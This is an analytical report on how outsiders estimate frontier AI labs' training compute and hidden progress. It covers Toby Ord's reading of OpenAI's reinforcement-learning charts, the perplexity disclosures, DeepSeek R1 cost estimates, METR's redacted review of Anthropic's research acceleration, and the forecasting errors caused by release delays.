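OpenAI published two charts with o1 that plotted accuracy on the AIME maths exam, one against the amount of reinforcement learning and the other against thinking time, but it left the numbers off the horizontal axes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, worked out that both axes were logarithmic and spanned a factor of almost exactly 100. He compared the slopes and checked them against a chart from the launch of o3 that used another version of the exam.

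| Chart | Increase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 launch, thinking time | 100× | 20% to 80% |
| o1 launch, reinforcement learning | 100× | 33% to 66% |
| o3 launch, reinforcement learning across o1 and o3 | 10,000× | 26% to 88% |

Ten times as much thinking time adds about 30 points, and ten times as much reinforcement learning adds about 16. Ord concludes that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

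The o3 chart showed that OpenAI had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. By Ord's rule, o1 should need about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well, and another OpenAI chart showed roughly that ratio. OpenAI didn't publish a training chart for GPT-5, but o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on tests of programming and science. Ord thought this was consistent with another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

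The step to GPT-5 is the weakest because it assumes that only the amount of compute changed. Better tasks, a better reward or a better training algorithm could also teach a model to reach answers in fewer tokens. If OpenAI had improved its methods enough, GPT-5 could have needed only three times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and outsiders would see the same results.

To turn the ratios into FLOP, one needs a starting point. Ord suggests, as an illustration, that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training o1. Epoch AI's guess for o1 was 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it for pre-training. If GPT-5 had a base of the same size, the two guesses together give:

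| | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| o3 | 4 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI's own guess for GPT-5's training compute was 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would mean that reinforcement learning used about two thirds as much compute as pre-training. This is compatible with Ord's view in October 2025 that OpenAI was close to using equal amounts for the two but had probably not reached that point. These figures could still all be wrong, because they depend on the same guess about the base model.

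Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total to train, a tenth of its estimate for o1. In 2025 it estimated that the main phase of R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the illustrative figure for o1. On these figures, the tenfold difference between the models would come almost entirely from pre-training, and OpenAI might have needed no more compute than DeepSeek to teach its model to reason.

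Ord also used the charts to forecast slower progress. While reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, a tenfold increase in it barely raised the total. Once it equals pre-training, as an xAI chart showed for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5. He estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. One reply to Ord is that a lab can turn extra thinking time into a lasting improvement by training its next model on the long solutions that the last one wrote. The charts don't show how much this helps.

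### OpenAI's chart of pre-training

Progress sped up in 2026, and OpenAI says pre-training was a large part of the reason. In November it published the log-perplexity (lower is better) of its pre-trained models. It gives GPT-3.5 about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and its models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a model scoring 0.99 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and one scoring 0.76 about 47%.

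thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, and steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came mostly from post-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. This supports Nesov's view that several of those models shared a base. It does not prove it, because two different models can have the same perplexity.

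Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A longer token is harder to predict, so a better model could get the same score as an older one. thezvi doubts this explanation but says that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out data. That data was OpenAI's own codebase, so the models' scores may differ from what they would get on other text.

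The chart also leaves out compute. If a lab learns to train an equally good base model with a fifth of the compute, its methods are five times as efficient, but the model's perplexity stays the same. Methods could therefore improve a good deal while the line stays flat, and larger runs alone could make it fall. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investments, and to a smaller extent to automation, but doesn't say how much research and compute each contributed.

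Companies are easier to compare when they use the same test. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokens, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use the data, and most outsiders can't run the test. The comparison shows that the two base models predict code about equally well, but not how much compute each company used.

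### What DeepSeek's disclosure showed

The clearest test of an outside estimate is R1. DeepSeek's original paper on the model described the training but not the cost. Epoch AI calculated the compute for the main phase of reinforcement learning, which produced a model called R1-Zero:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The number of steps and the average answer length came from charts in the paper. Of the 8 FLOP, 4 are for generating each token, twice the usual amount because of V3's unusual design, and 4 are for learning from it. DeepSeek had not said how many questions and answers it used in each step, so Epoch AI took these numbers from an earlier DeepSeek paper and called them the largest source of uncertainty.

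At V3's utilisation, this phase would have cost about $1 million. A second phase might have cost another $1 million, but DeepSeek might also have used half as many questions, so Epoch AI estimated $1 million for all the training after V3.

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that training R1 cost US$294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that the company used 512 H800 chips and had not previously released an estimate of R1's training cost. Epoch AI's estimate was too high by a factor of about 3.4. Both figures leave out the cost of V3, which was more than $5 million, and of all the experiments.

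The breakdown shows a larger error in the main phase. According to *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 198 hours and R1 for another 80, at $2 per chip-hour. The main phase therefore took about 101,000 chip-hours and cost about $203,000, a fifth of Epoch AI's $1 million. At the peak speed Epoch AI assumed, the chips could have performed at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, which is still below its estimate. At V3's utilisation of 23%, they would have performed about 1.3 × 10^23. The most likely cause of the error is the borrowed number of questions and answers.

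DeepSeek also denied training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, a practice that would have made these figures misleading. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, said he couldn't be completely sure of this. But he said other labs' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested that DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's outputs.

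Correcting the fivefold error lowers the estimate of R1's total compute only from about 3.9 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, because V3's pre-training accounts for nearly all of the total. The same error would matter much more for a newer model. If a lab used 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and another 10^26 for reinforcement learning, an outsider who overestimated the reinforcement learning fivefold would put the total at 6 × 10^26 instead of 2 × 10^26.

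## What do open-weight releases, company reports and outside reviewers reveal?

Outsiders also have some direct evidence about training, because labs and the reviewers they let in sometimes publish it. Reviewers who have seen a lab's internal data reveal the most about its current practice, even though the lab decides how much they can share. Next are the figures that companies publish about themselves, followed by closed labs' open-weight models. Outsiders can study the design of these models in full, but it may be well behind what the lab uses privately. Legally required reports reveal the least, because they deal with risk and contain little about methods.

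### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's list, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, historical data on its algorithms' efficiency, and about 15 interviews with key staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Someone with such data could calculate the company's software progress directly, whereas outsiders have had to guess at it.

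METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

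Anthropic had already published a similar figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The unreleased models changed the interpretation more than the number. They rule out the idea that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace, which, as thezvi points out, someone could argue from the public models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The oldest was therefore at least three months old when METR published its findings on 5 November.

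METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, software progress must have more than doubled. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and growth in training compute used to supply a share c of the progress. If progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, software progress speeds up by a factor of

(2 − c) ÷ (1 − c).

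With c at one half, that is 3. A lab whose methods used to become 3 times as efficient each year would now be improving them by 3^3 = 27 times a year. This is within Ho's range of 2× to 50×, but high enough to raise doubts about whether index points are a steady measure. METR notes that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look too large. But METR also warns that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

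METR's best guess was that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, that would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence. In a few cases, Anthropic had considered information too sensitive to share even with METR.

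Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is plausible, since explaining why a lab is getting faster would largely mean describing its methods.

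Outsiders have to trust METR on more than METR would like. METR said that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Someone else with the same access might have arrived at 1.4 or 2.5.

It is hard to say which way the arrangement biases the result. Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company has reasons to look both fast-moving and responsible. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but the companies let it use their models for free, and it depends on them for future access. Still, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking for one. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the labs closely from outside, had also guessed too low, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

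The terms of outside reviews vary. For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. It therefore helps to check each review's terms before drawing conclusions from what it leaves out.

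### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed what two of them said about automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted a missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research a great deal before automating it fully.

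The February report had no marked redactions. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not published, including internal tests and monitoring. Readers may not notice this kind of omission because, unlike a redaction, it leaves no mark in the text.

The August report covered a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research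 group says*. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, praised the August report for revealing a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. But METR's main criticisms of the two reports suggest that Anthropic was too quick to reassure. The company also had a practical reason to be slow to say it had reached the threshold, because it had planned to take serious security measures by then. Two reports are a small sample, but it would be sensible to treat a lab's own estimate of its acceleration as more likely too low than too high.

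### What eight times as much code implies

Outsiders can sometimes get a long way from one published number. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, who gave this as a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, worked out what it implied for research. If researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI, and their code output grows by a factor M, a standard economic model gives a growth in their total output of

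U = M^β.

If researchers spend half their time coding, U is √8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if extra code is a poor substitute for other research work. Researchers would then move their time away from coding, so they could have written 8 times as much code only if AI had made them more than 20 times as fast at it, which would leave them far more time for other work.

A lab's progress also depends on its compute, which AI help does not increase. Kwa uses Greenblatt's estimate that the overall speed-up is U^0.55, which comes to about 1.8. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, Kwa's rough central estimate, the real growth in code is 4.4-fold and the overall speed-up is about 1.5.

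A published number from the spring implied a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.8, close to what METR later attributed to AI after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The agreement is partly luck, since METR's estimate was for October, when Anthropic's models were better. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may write some code just because it has become easy.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

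OpenAI has disclosed more about how its researchers work than about what they have discovered. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In a November follow-up, OpenAI put the figure at $2,400.

It also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is equivalent to each researcher keeping about one agent running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

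Success rates are closer to what a forecaster needs. OpenAI estimated in November that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they choose tasks they expect an agent to manage, the rate overstates what agents could do across all research. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rate understates the improvement. For the September figures, OpenAI used an automatic classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In those figures, a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

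Companies sometimes reveal more than they state. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week the GPUs it allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. If A is the original Astra allocation and B the rest, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B is about 2.9 times A, and Astra had only about a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Earlier restrictions had probably already lowered that share. Even so, it is a reminder of how far a lab's total chip count can overstate the compute behind its best model.

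OpenAI chose these measures and used them to announce that it had met its own target of an "automated research intern", so it has some reason to prefer figures that make its agents look useful. But it says that the overall pace of progress probably won't match them, and it has called for labs to be legally required to track progress toward recursive self-improvement in public.

### The perplexity figures

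OpenAI revealed more in November, when it published the perplexity of its pre-trained models in an essay by Pachocki. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

Log-perplexity is an average over the test text. If a model gives the T correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T.

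Raising e to this power gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The table assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's model that began to solve open maths problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

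The steps look small partly because text is never fully predictable, so no model can reach zero error. Nobody knows the lowest possible error, but if it were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the avoidable error, and an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. OpenAI expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as its models approach this limit.

OpenAI's chart supports some earlier outside estimates. In 2025 Transformer reported that Epoch AI thought OpenAI had used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and that Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more than either. On the chart, GPT-4.5 is ahead of the models that came immediately after it, and the newest models are far ahead of GPT-4.5. Outsiders got the direction right, but the chart can't confirm their figures because it doesn't show compute. *Algorithmic progress in language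 models* could separate better methods from larger runs because it had both log-perplexity and training compute for 231 models, whereas OpenAI published only the perplexity.

The chart also includes an internal model that is further ahead of GPT-6.2, as thezvi notes. Labs rarely publish scores for unreleased models.

Comparing labs is harder, because they split text into tokens differently. Say one lab splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.90, and another splits it into 225 and has 1.00. Multiplying tokens by log-perplexity gives 225 for both, so the two models predict the file equally well, though the first lab's lower score looks better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing that total by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Ord doubts the flat stretch of OpenAI's chart for the same reason. If the company's newer way of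 splitting text produced 8% fewer tokens (an invented figure), a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.99 instead of 0.91, and the line would look flat despite an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

OpenAI also chose the text, using its own codebase because it relies on that score most. If OpenAI's agents wrote some of the code, models trained on similar agents' output might predict it more easily, which could make OpenAI's recent models look better than they are. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a broader objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

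Anthropic has not published equivalent figures. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, strongly suspects that they are in the part of METR's report that Anthropic removed, and argues that OpenAI's decision to disclose its own shows they can't be very commercially sensitive. thezvi adds that securities law may prevent Anthropic from publishing them until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

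### gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which let anyone inspect a recent OpenAI design. Both are mixtures of experts. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and OpenAI stored most of the parameters in about four bits each. Its layers alternate between attention over the whole text and attention over only the most recent part, which reduces the computation needed for long texts.

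Researchers already knew all these techniques. OpenAI's advantage may have come from its data and post-training, or it may have kept its best designs out of a model it was about to give away. The weights don't show which explanation is right. They also give little evidence about methods that depend on scale, because the model uses so few parameters at a time.

OpenAI's model card, the document it published with the models, left out most of the recipe. It described the pre-training text as mainly English, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, but did not give the amount or the mix. It compared the reinforcement learning to o3's without listing the tasks, the rewards or the compute. It did disclose that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, that is

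2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If OpenAI had used all of this time for pre-training, the model would have seen about 74 trillion tokens, five times as many as Llama 3.1. A good part of the time probably went to reinforcement learning, but the card gives no breakdown.

OpenAI's open-weight model took less compute to train than the corrected estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI reported that it came close to o4-mini on reasoning tests. This is weaker evidence of efficient methods than it looks, because OpenAI had much stronger models to distil from, and the model's compute total would not include the compute used to train them.

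METR reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss before the release and published a summary in October 2025, but the review covered only the methods for testing the models' risks. OpenAI alone decided what to reveal about training, and a company has little reason to publish a design that would help its rivals. An analyst can safely assume that OpenAI's private methods in August 2025 were at least as good as those in gpt-oss, but the release, now sixteen months old, doesn't show how much better they may have been.

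### Reports under California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report covers details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require developers to disclose the model's size, training compute or methods.

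The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are the most relevant documents for estimating the release delay. The largest developers send them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. State officials could therefore learn that a company is worried about an unreleased model months before anyone else outside the company, though they would still learn little about how the company trained it.

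Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than a voluntary report, where a developer can omit evidence without saying so. But the rule doesn't cover information that was never in the document, and developers don't have to include their training methods.

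The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company takes a greater legal risk by misstating something there than by leaving it out. But the companies write the assessments, choose the thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that companies are more likely to understate the pace of AI progress than to overstate it. The state has no duty to publish its summaries, which would let outsiders check.

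## What errors does the gap cause in capability forecasts?

Someone who forecasts from public information alone will usually underestimate the labs' current abilities. They may also underestimate the pace of progress if the gap is growing, or overestimate it if the gap is shrinking.

### How a changing gap distorts the trend

Let C(t) be the capability of a lab's best model at time t, measured on some index, and let L(t) be the gap, meaning how long ago the lab had what the public has now. The capability that the public sees is then

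P(t) = C(t − L(t)).

For someone who tests the models on sale, L is the release delay. For someone who works from published training methods, it is the method lead. Differentiating gives the slope of the public trend:

P′(t) = C′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t)).

L′ is how fast the gap grows. If the gap lengthens by half a month every month, L′ is 0.5. When a lab improves at a steady pace, C′ is constant, so the public slope is the true slope times (1 − L′).

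If the gap is constant, L′ is zero, so the public sees the correct pace of progress but an outdated level of capability. If the gap grows from 2 to 8 months over a year, L′ is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, and progress looks half as fast as it is. The table shows a hypothetical lab that gains one index point a month for three years.

| | Lab's best model | Gap | Public's best model | Public gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
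| Start | 100 | 2 months | 98 | |
| After one year | 112 | 8 months | 104 | 6 |
| After two years | 124 | 8 months | 116 | 12 |
| After three years | 136 | 2 months | 134 | 18 |

Someone who extends the first year's public trend would expect a score of 116 after three years. The lab will be at 136, so the forecast is 20 points too low. Eight of those points come from the gap and twelve from the wrong slope, and the slope error grows the further ahead one forecasts. In the third year the gap shrinks and public progress is three times as fast as in the first. Commentators would probably call this an acceleration, although the lab's pace never changed.

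If the lab speeds up, even a constant gap in months causes forecast errors. The C′ in the formula is the lab's pace L months ago, so the public trend keeps its old slope for L months after the lab speeds up. The gap in points also widens. A four-month gap is four points when the lab gains one point a month and eight when it gains two.

Labs release models at intervals. Between releases the gap grows by a month every month (L′ is 1) and the public sees no progress, then on release day the gap drops suddenly. The formula is therefore only useful over periods that include several releases, and a change in how often labs release models can look like a change in the pace of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from a release every 120 days to one every 51, which cut the average age of the newest model from about 60 days to 25. If that 35-day drop were spread over a year, it would add about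 10% to the public slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting releases, and its conclusions held up.

There is weak evidence that the gap is growing at Anthropic. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.7 times as fast as before by the company's own count, and 1.9 times as fast by METR's count, which includes unreleased models. If that were the only difference between the two counts, 1 − L′ would be 1.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.9, and the gap would be growing by a little over a month a year. But the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error.

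### Academic tests of outdated models

Forecasters who rely on academic papers face a further delay, because researchers publish their results months after testing a model, when better models are on sale. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May and revised in September, measured how far behind such papers are.

Two researchers searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 records that mentioned language models. They used a language model to pick out the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For each paper, they compared the strongest tested model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) with that of the best model publicly available on the day of the test.

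Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could process stated when testing took place, so they assumed that the others ran their tests 180 days before publication. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. The best public score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the typical paper was about a year out of date when its tests were run, and further out of date by the time it was published.

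The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed 180 days between testing and publication. The gap falls to 3.83 points if testing took place a year before publication, and rises to 14.84 if it took place on publication day. In the 746 papers that stated a date and had a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about four months. Researchers who state a date may be more careful than most, so I expect the typical gap to be between four months and a year.

 

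The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. The best public models gained about 10 points a year and the models in the literature only about 6, so someone who judged progress from these papers would have seen roughly 60% of the true pace. The gap grew partly because frontier progress sped up, which increases the gap in points even when the gap in months stays the same. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

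Readers often can't tell that a result is out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their study drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about the models tested, and the odds of an abstract doing this rose by 23% a year. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on.

The audit has limits. Many papers named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5. A more generous reading lowers the median gap from 10.45 points to 9.01. The researchers didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They found no clear difference in how outdated the models were between papers with negative findings and papers with positive ones. They measured the distance to the best model on sale, and the distance to the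 labs' own best models is longer by the release delay.

### The forecast that missed reasoning

A forecaster who follows every release can still miss a new method. In June 2024 Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers AI, predicted that the next generation of language models would be a much smaller step than the one from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. His reasons, which he later reprinted in The Obsolete Newsletter, were that progress since GPT-4 had been marginal, people in the labs were passing on discouraging rumours, and good training data was running out. He also thought that next-word prediction and human feedback might have limits, and that popular benchmarks didn't measure what people cared about.

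His reasons were sensible, and he even added in brackets that reinforcement learning with self-play "may totally work!" But OpenAI already had its reasoning method by then. A month after the forecast, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) cited two people who had seen demonstrations earlier that year of a system answering science and maths questions that no commercially available model could answer. Reuters had also seen an internal document that described the project's goals but not how it worked. OpenAI released o1 that September.

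At first the forecast seemed to hold up. In November 2024 Lovely pointed to press reports that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved far less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3, though he noted that o1 might offer another way forward. In December OpenAI announced o3, which made large gains on hard tests. In January, in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely wrote of his claim that there had been only marginal improvements since GPT-4, "I now think I was wrong." He thought progress was continuing and might be accelerating. In his essay for Time, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (2025), he noted that several major newspapers had run headlines about a slowdown around the time of the o3 announcement.

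Scores that Epoch AI has since calculated give an idea of the size of the error. The best public score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 132.3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. If that pace had continued, it would have reached about 139 by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a score of 150. The early scores have wide error bars, but a forecast based on them would have been about 11 points too low, which is about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

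Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, speeding up in April 2024. On METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. The 2026 analysis compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

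The fourth measure, based on machine-learning puzzles in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration relied heavily on programming and maths, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A forecast of slow progress might therefore have been more accurate for tasks that are hard to check.

Lovely was largely right about the part of the work he could see. Orion became GPT-4.5, which scored 137, five points below o1. Lovely had relied partly on rumours from the labs, so talking to insiders doesn't protect a forecaster from error if the insiders are discussing a different project.

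### DeepSeek's six million dollars

Missing information can also make public methods look better than they are. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a paper putting the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour (quoted in Stratechery). DeepSeek said in the paper that this covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. US labs hadn't published equivalent figures, and when R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, many people compared the roughly $6 million for V3 with the billions that US labs were spending in total.

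Several people objected at the time. One commentator thought a lab could train such a model for $6 million only if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that DeepSeek "seems to have only reported the cost of the final training round" (Fortune, 2025). A fairer comparison uses the same measure for each lab, either the cost of the final run or wider spending.

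| | DeepSeek | A US lab |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million (V3) | A few tens of millions of dollars (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Wider spending | About $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them | About $5 billion on research compute in 2024 (OpenAI) |

SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's wider spending covers several years and includes chips that DeepSeek shared with its parent hedge fund, so the second row is only a rough comparison. Even so, the ratio in each row is probably below ten. Dividing figures from different rows, OpenAI's $5 billion by DeepSeek's $5.6 million, gives about 900.

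The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the most detailed reply from a US lab. He argued that V3 was roughly what one should have expected. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by January 2025. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, and he estimated that it was about as good as a model trained with half the compute. On these figures, a model about eight times cheaper than Sonnet would be normal for that date.

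Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits "a few $10M's" for Sonnet. Amodei allowed a little too much time, though, since he also wrote that V3 was close to US models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Doubling that factor for V3's weaker performance implies that Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million, which still fits.

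Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls on chips. He gave no exact cost, and the fourfold rate was his guess. But his objection to comparing the cost of one training run with a whole budget doesn't depend on those numbers, and DeepSeek's own paper supports it.

The mistake leads to bad forecasts. If DeepSeek's methods had been 900 times as efficient as OpenAI's, they would have been almost five years ahead, assuming efficiency improves fourfold a year, and the leading labs would have had no lead in methods. Some people also concluded that labs would soon need fewer chips, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei replied that labs use their efficiency gains to train better models. OpenAI's spending on research compute kept growing, to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why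 GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

### The hidden GPT-5

People who know that labs hold models back can also overestimate what the labs have. In January 2025, *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, from Alberto Romero's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that OpenAI probably already had a working GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use. According to the theory, OpenAI was using the large model to teach smaller ones, which it could sell cheaply to its 300 million users, and might never release the original. Romero thought Anthropic was doing the same with Claude Opus 3.5, and cited press reports that both companies' large models had been disappointing for their cost. He admitted that the theory was "just speculation".

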